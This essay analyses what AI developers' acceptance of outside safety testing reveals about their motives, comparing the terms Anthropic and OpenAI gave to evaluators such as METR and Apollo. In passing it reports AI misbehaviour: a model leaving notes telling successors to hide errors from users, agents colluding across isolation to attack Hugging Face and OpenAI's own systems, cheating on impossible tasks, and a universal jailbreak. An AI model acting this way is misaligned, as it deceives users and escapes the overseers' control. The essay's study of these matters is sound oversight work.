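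Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond what the Act required, and would hold back AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would damage innovation and that the copyright terms went too far.

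The Commission answered that a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does so, and that it may receive more requests for information than a signatory would. The law left Meta a choice about signing, since Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI faced the same Act and signed the whole code, though Google voiced its own worries about slower innovation.

Meta may still have had more reason than the others to fear the code. It had released the weights of its Llama models, and a company can't monitor or recall copies that other people have downloaded. Meta might have struggled to meet terms that OpenAI could meet by watching its own servers. But Meta chose to release the weights, so this constraint partly reflects its own earlier judgment of the danger.

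Meta turned down the whole code, so its refusal is weak evidence of its attitude to outside testing. A company that objected only to the copyright terms would have done the same as one that wanted to keep evaluators out. xAI's choice is more informative because it accepted the chapter that calls for outside evaluation while rejecting others, so fear of evaluators can't have been its main objection to the code. Still, the Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign, so xAI gave up less than a company that volunteered where no such law applied.

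### Chinese developers

In China, the law largely determines whether companies accept outside testing. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Political content is a major part of these checks. Compliance shows that a company wants to do business in China, but it shows almost nothing about the company's view of catastrophic risk.

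Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. Zhipu AI joined the international safety commitments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and that December 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that cover safety testing. Much less is public about whether they let independent outsiders examine unreleased models, so the promises are hard to check.

Western testers usually test Chinese models after release. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so in 2025 CAISI could download and evaluate DeepSeek's models without the company's permission. Publishing weights gives outsiders more access in one respect than Anthropic or OpenAI gives AISI, because anyone can inspect the internals and retrain the model. But if outsiders then find a danger, the developer can't withdraw the copies. A company might publish its weights because it isn't worried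 about this risk, or because it thinks wide inspection makes AI safer.

A Chinese developer that wanted American officials to test an unreleased model would face obstacles in both countries. The senators mention one Chinese laboratory that is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Chinese officials may not want a rival government to see the country's best models before release. The absence of such testing is therefore very weak evidence that Chinese developers think their models are safe.

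### Pretexts and resistance

An outside constraint can also serve as an excuse. A developer that is tired of a tester's criticism may welcome a government request to exclude that tester, and may restrict access more than the request requires.

In June Anthropic shut off American customers as well as foreigners, although the directive covered only foreigners. The shutdown deprived the company of revenue from hundreds of millions of users, and it restored access within a day of the controls ending. A company looking for an excuse is unlikely to have chosen one that hurt it so much. Shutting AISI out of Mythos 5.1 may have hurt Anthropic very little, so a pretext is harder to rule out in that case.

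How hard a company resists a constraint is further evidence of what it believes. Anthropic obeyed the June directive but objected the same day, arguing that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that over 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Anthropic's objection suggests that it thought Fable safe enough to sell, or badly wanted to sell it. It doesn't suggest indifference to AI risk in general, because Anthropic said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by law.

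Anthropic made no comparable protest on behalf of AISI in September, when protesting was riskier than it had been in June. In June the government had already taken the models off the market, so Anthropic had less to lose by complaining. By September it had products on sale that the same officials could shut off again within hours. Its silence therefore may not mean that it cares more about its customers than about British testers.

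In the argument for concern, the worried developer gained $10 million by accepting a burdensome test from helpful testers. If it sees a 5% chance that the White House will retaliate, at a cost of $500 million, the expected penalty of $25 million exceeds that gain, and it will refuse. Its refusal would show only that the test was worth less than $25 million to it. The larger the threat, the less an observer can learn from a company's refusal. Admitting the testers despite the threat would be much stronger evidence of concern than any acceptance that officials welcomed.

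Anthropic had been willing to displease officials before. The Decoder reports that it welcomed the executive order of 2 June but released Fable 5 a week later, without waiting for the government to set up the body that could have approved the release. "They screwed us," one official told Axios. Anthropic evidently didn't consider itself bound by a voluntary scheme in early June. If it followed a voluntary request in September, it most likely did so because it had learned from the shutdown what could happen if it ignored officials. A sceptic might reply that Anthropic gives way to the government over testing but not when sales are at stake.

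Outsiders would not see any private resistance. Anthropic said in its announcement that it wanted to give international partners access to Mythos 5.1 as soon as possible. On 9 September Teresa Carlson, who runs its public-sector business, told a conference that the company wanted the "five eye community" to have all its tools, according to FedScoop (2026). The Five Eyes are an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Carlson's remark is only weak evidence that Anthropic was pressing for AISI's access, because she was talking about tools the company sells.

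What Anthropic does once the constraint ends will be better evidence than anything it says about the constraint. If AISI receives a model after American testers finish with it, the White House request probably explains the gap in September. If AISI still doesn't have the model after foreign customers get it, the request will no longer explain the refusal, and Anthropic's own reasons will matter again.

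## Whether the terms of access tell the motives apart

By November 2026, observers could learn very little about a developer's beliefs from its signature on a testing agreement, because companies that disagreed about how dangerous AI is had signed the same documents. But these companies gave outside testers access on very different terms. If accepting testing shows anything about what a developer believes, most of the evidence should be in those terms.

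Sceptics can reply that lawyers write the contracts and would protect the company's secrets whatever its leaders thought about AI risk. So the terms are useful evidence only if different motives lead to different terms and nothing more ordinary, such as legal caution, explains the differences.

### What each motive predicts

Five terms matter most:

- what testers see, meaning which models, records and staff they can examine, and whether they may follow up something unexpected
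- who chooses the testers and who pays them
- who decides what they publish
- whether findings bind, so that a bad result obliges the developer to do something, such as delay a release
- whether the developer can revoke access, by ending the agreement or narrowing it

| Term | Concern about the risk | Confidence of passing | Reputation | Outside constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What testers see | Anywhere that faults may hide | What the developer has already checked | Enough to sound generous | What the law or officials ask for |
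| Who chooses and pays | The ablest critics, with outside money | Testers the public trusts | Known names unlikely to cause trouble | Testers that officials accept |
| Who controls publication | No firm prediction | The testers | The developer | Whoever the rules name |
| Whether findings bind | Yes | Yes, since failure seems unlikely | No | Only where the rules require it |
| Whether access can end | Hard to end | Ends with the test | Easy to end | Lasts as long as the pressure |

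A developer that worries about its model needs the testers to tell its engineers what is wrong. It doesn't need them to tell the newspapers, and may not want them to if the finding would help an attacker. A confident developer does need an audience, and a report that it could have censored won't impress one. So a developer that insists on approving reports is probably not acting mainly from confidence, but it may still be worried. (Some worried leaders will want publication anyway, because they don't trust rivals or their own successors to act on a private warning.)

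What testers are allowed to see is a better indication of whether a developer is concerned about risk or confident its model will pass, because a developer that only wants to be seen passing will limit testers to areas it already knows.

Bayes' rule extends to several motives at once. We start by giving each motive a 25% chance of being the main one. We multiply that chance by the probability that a developer with that motive would offer a given term, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The probabilities below are invented.

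| | Concern | Confidence | Reputation | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would give up its veto over reports | 50% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Would let testers look wherever they like | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Main motive, after the first term | 33% | 40% | 7% | 20% |
| Main motive, after both terms | 71% | 17% | 3% | 9% |

Giving up the veto makes reputation much less likely as the main motive but barely raises the probability that the motive is concern. The second term accounts for most of that rise. Multiplying the effects of the two terms treats them as separate decisions. If a general counsel who isn't much afraid of leaks readily approved both, the second adds little evidence to the first, and the observer's estimate should stay closer to 33% than to 71%.

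### How much testers take on trust

Brundage and colleagues define four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much testers can see. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

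They also set conditions for the other terms. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties to the company and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. The company could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full text. That last condition would make it possible to tell secrecy from censorship, since someone outside the company could judge what the redactions hid.

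The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which OpenAI later chose as evaluators. The paper therefore partly describes the access evaluators would like to have, but it still gives a reasonable measure of how much a company could hide. So a move from the first level to the second is better evidence that a company is honest than that it is worried about AI risk.

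### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026, a month after Amodei called for evaluators with employee-like access. The main partner is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

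Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

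Those terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

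Anthropic had already given METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a pilot review in October 2025 (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR read the unredacted version of another Anthropic risk report and assessed the company's decisions about what to remove (METR, 2026). This unusual access came months before the attack on Hugging Face made outside scrutiny popular, which is evidence against a purely reputational motive.

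### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each of which has its own task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would get model checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, "based on what each evaluation needs".

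Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. A team of six will spend four months on this, according to the Apollo announcement quoted by Zvi. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't tried it while OpenAI's staff used them, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

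METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is adjusted towards the behaviour that scores well.) Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR also planned another assessment of the monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of what it learns.

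UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest others.

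| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | Material that OpenAI and the assessor agree is needed for a set task |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Choice of testers | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
| Publication | No prior approval; narrow redactions | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
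| Reply to redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Power to stop training or a release | None reported | None reported |
| Duration | No end date reported | Apollo's pilot lasts four months |

METR worked with both companies, so its expertise and reputation for keeping secrets can't explain why it got employee-like access at Anthropic, but access to one training run and some work on monitors at OpenAI. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, Anthropic's terms for METR look closer to the second level, because METR can examine practices across the company. OpenAI's terms give assessors deep access to particular systems but leave them dependent on OpenAI for anything outside their task.

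Comparing only the companies' best terms makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, but Apollo doesn't need OpenAI's, so a small evaluator might prefer OpenAI's contract. OpenAI has also admitted four organisations to sensitive work, whereas METR was the only one in Anthropic's top tier when Anthropic announced its terms.

Both companies have given testers far more access than was normal a year earlier. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints and the final release candidates. Training records allow testers to answer questions that they can't settle by querying a model. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which tests whether AI models resist being shut down, gives an example in TecnoAndroid's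 *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*: a model may do well in a shutdown test because its developer trained it on that kind of test, and only someone with the training data can tell.

OpenAI's choice of tasks is some evidence that it is concerned about AI risk. The company had already published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left notes telling its successors to hide errors from users. It then asked outsiders to search its largest training run for more failures like this. A developer that only wanted to be seen passing would have picked a task less likely to expose problems.

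### The negotiations over publication

In September Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But according to Reuters, two people familiar with the negotiations said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

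Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only from new evaluators, while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

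These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a company can give up approval of the whole text and still control the evidence by deciding what counts as confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Earlier in the year, developers had a similar power over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), since each participating company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. The October terms gave METR considerably more freedom than that.

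How much a reader can learn from a test report depends partly on whether the testers may say that findings were removed. Suppose outsiders test 100 models, 20 of which have a serious fault, and find the fault in 12. If the developers remove those findings and forbid the testers to mention the removal, all 100 reports look clean, and a reader of any one of them should still put the chance of a serious fault at 20%.

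Suppose the testers can now say when a developer has removed something important. The developers still remove the 12 findings of serious faults, calling them trade secrets, and they remove real trade secrets from a quarter of the other 88 reports, so 34 reports carry a warning. Fourteen of the models in those 34 reports (41%) have a serious fault: the 12 that testers found and 2 that they missed. Among the 66 models whose reports carry no warning, 9% have one. A reader can learn from a warning that a serious fault is more likely, but can't tell whether the developer removed a danger or a trade secret. METR's right to question a redaction publicly helps with this, because METR has seen the removed text.

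Real redactions are harder to classify than those in the example. On 5 November METR published a separate study of Anthropic and found that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. The redacted material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore had to take a good part of METR's argument on trust.

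Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic kept the causes of the speed-up private because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

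A company that wanted to protect its lead would redact the same pages as one that feared a race, so the redactions are not evidence for either motive. McCandlish's explanation may well be sincere, but the redactions don't support it.

### Staff interviews and the dismissals at OpenAI

Critics of OpenAI's terms have focused on access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation.

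Apollo also can't publish information from an interview with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule has a good purpose, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date. But it is most restrictive when an interview would be most useful, such as when an employee says that managers ignored a warning nobody wrote down. Apollo can't prove this independently, and OpenAI, which employs the managers, decides whether to confirm it. An employee who knows this, and knows that OpenAI approved the meeting, has less reason to mention the warning.

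OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI dismissed three researchers six weeks before it announced these terms. It said on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that some of the violations involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal alleged that they had shared confidential information with a safety group helping to analyse OpenAI's models. Nobody has publicly identified the group or the material, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*.

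The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced its terms, he wrote that auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access, not if the company hires them for a specific job. He thought Altman's promise in September had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

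The researchers may have broken a real rule, and OpenAI may also have become less willing to allow outside testing. Nearly any technology company would dismiss staff it found had passed secrets to outsiders, whatever it thought about AI risk, so the dismissals alone are poor evidence about OpenAI's beliefs. Korbak had written publicly in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very glad to be allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated this criticism, but it could still object to employees helping an evaluator in ways it hadn't approved.

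The dismissals help explain the interview rules. A company that believes its staff have just leaked to an evaluator will want a list of who may speak to the next one. The dismissals may also make the interviews less informative, because the remaining employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs over dealings with outsiders.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Both companies chose their own evaluators. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its main funders belong to the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with AI risk. Another objection is that in 2022 Open Philanthropy, a foundation Holden Karnofsky then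 helped run, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the research centre from which METR later separated. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister.

METR answers that it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. Its August 2026 funding update reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to METR's list of publications, so an old grant of $1.5 million gives nobody much influence over it. METR does receive free access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. That saves money, but METR depends more on the access itself than on the savings, because it couldn't do much of its work without access.

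METR has criticised Anthropic in public despite their shared friends and outlook, and this is better evidence of its independence than its accounts are. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI doing AI research, and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

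Sharing a developer's view of AI could still affect which questions METR thinks of asking. Evaluators who share that view may concentrate on models that escape control and pay less attention to other harms, such as the effect of chatbots on lonely teenagers. That would make them a worse check on the company as a whole, but it wouldn't make their findings about loss of control less honest.

Evaluators' dependence on access is harder to answer. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or not, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, has been candid about this. The two organisations said that they edited the emphasis and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI, and that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents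 influenced how they drafted and redacted it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where the text says so, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

An evaluator in that position may soften a report without anyone asking it to. The developer can then truthfully say that it censored nothing, and readers who check only the contract will think the evaluator wrote more freely than it did.

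Commercial ties raise clearer conflicts of interest. In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic and helps its own clients adopt Claude, so a damning report from Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. This gives Faculty good reason to guard its reputation, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

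Goodfire's position at OpenAI is less clear. Zvi thought its task closely resembled contract work, since the findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. That refusal suggests Goodfire is presumably not desperate to please OpenAI, but it might still gain from a later sale to a developer, an incentive that METR, as a nonprofit, does not have.

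In September, evaluators jointly tried to set minimum conditions for their work in a public letter, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. If all evaluators refused to work without these conditions, companies would find it harder to play them off against each other. Brundage and colleagues also suggest an official body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

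A developer's choice of evaluator is weak evidence of its motive, because few organisations are qualified. A company worried about AI risk might choose METR for its skill, while a confident company, or one that cared only about its image, might choose it for its reputation. Choosing a business partner is more suspicious, but Anthropic has chosen both METR and a business partner.

### Trade secrets, bargaining and copying

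The obvious innocent explanation for narrow terms is that AI companies want to protect valuable secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believed they had reached no sensitive information in either incident, but a developer could still reasonably have hesitated to give METR its training code.

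Trade secrets are a good explanation for limits that both companies impose, such as the protection of confidential technical details. They explain the difference between the companies less well, because Anthropic has about as much to lose from a leak as OpenAI does. OpenAI's own circumstances might explain it. The company had just dismissed three people over confidential information, and in the week of its announcement California sued it, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawyers defending such a case would want to know which employees were talking to outsiders and what they were saying. That concern could have led OpenAI to adopt the approved list even if its leaders were as worried about AI as Anthropic's.

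Terms also result from bargaining, so they reflect the evaluator's strength as well as the developer's wishes. METR had money, a reputation that Anthropic needed and the support of the open letter. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published proposals for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. SecureBio, which was new to this kind of work at Anthropic, got weaker terms and had to ask permission to publish, while METR could publish freely. Anthropic's wish to learn about its models does not obviously explain this difference on its own, since it counts biological weapons among the gravest dangers. Anthropic's explanation is that new evaluators must first establish a working relationship, which is reasonable but concerns trust in the evaluator rather than the size of the risk.

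The comparison is harder still because OpenAI could have copied Anthropic, which made its pledge and published its terms first. In September Anthropic had already ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo contains a similar rule. By then, refusing such a rule would have made OpenAI look worse than its rival. The clauses the two companies share are therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI believes. The clauses where OpenAI departed from Anthropic's terms are better evidence, and most of these are narrower, limiting access to approved staff and set tasks and giving it an end date.

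Anthropic's terms deserve more weight for the same reason, though not full weight, because it expected to gain from being first. As a rough guess, suppose that a developer would offer employee-like access 30% of the time if concern were a large part of its motive and 12% of the time if it weren't. An observer who began at even odds would be 71% confident that Anthropic was concerned. For OpenAI's terms, which are narrower but cover its largest training run, 40% and 30% might be fair, which would make the observer 57% confident that OpenAI was concerned. Both arrangements are evidence of concern, and the difference between them is too small to show that one company is worried and the other isn't.

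As far as anyone has reported, neither company has agreed to let an evaluator that finds something alarming stop a training run or a release, and neither has given up its right to decline to renew the arrangement. These are the two terms on which a company worried about risk and a company seeking a good reputation would differ most. A worried company might have a good reason to hold back here too, since it may not want six outsiders with a few months' experience of its systems to overrule its own safety staff. It could still promise to delay a release until its board had answered an evaluator's objection in writing. That would reveal no secrets and leave the decision with the company, so a developer that refused even this could not easily blame trade secrets.

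## Whether conduct after bad results tells the motives apart

Companies agree to outside testing before anyone knows what the testers will find. At that stage, a developer that worries about AI risk and one that wants good publicity can sign the same contract, and both may intend to keep it. They have more reason to behave differently from each other once testers find something bad, because the next test then looks much more damaging to the company.

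### What a bad result changes

For a developer that only wants people to see it pass, a test is worth *b − K − (q × h)*, which is the gain in trust minus the cost of the test and the expected harm from a damaging finding. Using the earlier figures of $25 million for *b*, $15 million for *K* and $50 million for *h*, the developer expects to gain $7.5 million if it puts *q* at 5%. If the testers then find a serious fault and the developer raises *q* to 50% for the next round, it would expect to lose $15 million on another test, so it has reason to shorten or avoid it.

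A concerned developer raises *q* too, but the fault also makes it think harm is more likely. Suppose its estimate of *p* rises from 10% to 20%, testers can remove a fifth of the risk, and the possible loss is 2,000. The next test then reduces the expected loss by 80 and has a net benefit of 65.

The two developers behave more alike if the public knows about the fault. After a scandal, people watch whether the company still lets testers in, so *b* rises. If *b* rises to 45, the developer that cares only about its image gains 5 from another test and accepts. Continued access is therefore better evidence of concern when only the developer and the testers know about the fault, but outsiders seldom hear of those cases.

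A developer's actions besides admitting testers are also evidence of its motives. Fixing a fault is usually cheap, and a developer with any of the four motives has reason to do it. Delaying a release or stopping a training run sacrifices revenue or gives rivals time to get ahead, so an unworried company is less likely to do either. If the testing itself is dangerous, a worried developer may be more likely than an unworried one to stop it.

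### Short tests of o3 in April 2025

An early dispute was more about testing delaying a release than about bad results. TechBriefly (2025) reported that testers complained OpenAI had given them six months with GPT-4 but was allowing less than a week for o3, a new reasoning model. They had discovered some worrying capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder reported that OpenAI attributed some of the speed to automated testing.

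METR published its preliminary results for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had worked in "a relatively short time" with simple software around the model, and that more effort would probably have revealed higher performance. TechCrunch later added a correction, which appears in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, explaining that METR had not meant that it had less time than with o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

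METR's remark is therefore not evidence that OpenAI had become less careful since o1. But the other testers' comparison with GPT-4 still indicates that testing time had shrunk as the models became more capable.

A reputational motive fits such a short test well, because most readers of a launch document notice that METR tested the model but not how long the test lasted. Confidence fits too, because a developer that trusts its own automated tests will expect outsiders to add little and will be reluctant to wait for them while rivals release new models. Concern about risk fits less well, though a worried company might think a week is enough to catch the worst dangers. OpenAI also reported Apollo's unwelcome finding that the two models could deceive people in pursuit of a goal, but it described this as generally harmless and released the models.

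### GPT-5.5 and the missing second test

A clearer case came a year later. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI found it more capable on individual hacking tasks than any other model AISI had tested. AISI also tested the safeguards meant to keep the public from using those abilities. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of prohibited requests.

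OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. It added that other outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not properly test that version, but OpenAI released the model to the public anyway.

The fix is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. A worried developer would fix such a fault to prevent attacks, a confident one to restore its record, and one that cared about its image to avoid headlines. A second test by the same experts would have been more informative. They had just broken the safeguards and were well placed to break them again, so a developer that feared the fault was still there would have had a strong reason to wait for their results.

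But OpenAI had also hired others to attack the new version. If it thought they were as good as AISI's experts, it would have expected a further test to remove little risk. The reason AISI could not check the final version matters too. A launch date that left no time would be much stronger evidence against concern than a technical fault in the version AISI received. OpenAI's conduct fits confidence best, but it also fits a company that wanted AISI's involvement without the delay.

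Anthropic had handled similar abilities differently by keeping the first Mythos model from the public. Transformer quotes Altman comparing this to announcing that you have built a bomb and will sell people a shelter for $100 million, which he called "incredible marketing". As a rival, he had an interest in saying so, but a company could give up sales to improve its reputation. Still, Anthropic lost more revenue by withholding Mythos than OpenAI would have lost by waiting a few days for AISI, so a company that didn't believe in the risk would have been less likely to make Anthropic's choice.

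### Fable 5 and the clearinghouse

Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 without waiting for the government to set up the clearinghouse that could have approved it.

Officials thought that Anthropic had disregarded the order. The Decoder reported that one of them also accused the company of knowing beforehand that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards, and told Axios that it "took the wrong fork" at every turn. On this account, Anthropic praised government oversight while it required no sacrifice, then ignored it when a product was ready.

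The Decoder replied that everyone who works closely with these models knows people can break them, so knowing that a jailbreak was possible proves very little. How much damage a jailbreak allows and how quickly the developer responds matter more. The security experts who defended Anthropic argued that Fable was not uniquely good at finding software flaws. On launch day, some people in their field had even dismissed its safeguards as overkill.

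The order was voluntary, and the clearinghouse did not yet exist. Waiting for it to open would have reduced the risk only by delaying it. AISI had already helped test the safeguards, so Anthropic had not avoided outsiders. Its decision not to wait seems best explained by confidence in Fable and a wish to sell it. A desire to please officials is an unlikely motive, since they were the people most likely to be offended.

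Amodei's 2023 statement that a jailbreak could one day be a matter of life or death is more awkward for Anthropic than the officials' complaint. Either he did not think Fable had reached that point, or he thought its safeguards were good enough. The first explanation fits Anthropic's later finding that weaker models could do what the jailbreak got Fable to do. Neither explanation suggests he had stopped worrying about more capable models.

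### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, a far worse result than a broken safeguard. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only a week after the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

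OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July and reached an agreement with METR and Redwood eight days later. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000, for their analysis.

METR had already described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, and The Decoder summarised its requirements. These provide a standard for judging how much OpenAI allowed.

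| What METR thought investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5% of the agents), but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, including the models' private reasoning; most lacked small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

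OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, and it had quarantined the model's weights. Quarantining them is a sensible precaution after such an attack, so the first gap is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to hide something.

The limits on scope are harder to judge. The investigators had seven questions to answer, about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. OpenAI itself added the last question, about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the attack, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. They also could not study the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

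A critical report on these subjects could have done OpenAI the most harm, in court or with the public. A company protecting its reputation would want outsiders to study the agents' strange behaviour but not its managers. But METR itself had said that a narrow first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and OpenAI was still trying to work out what had happened.

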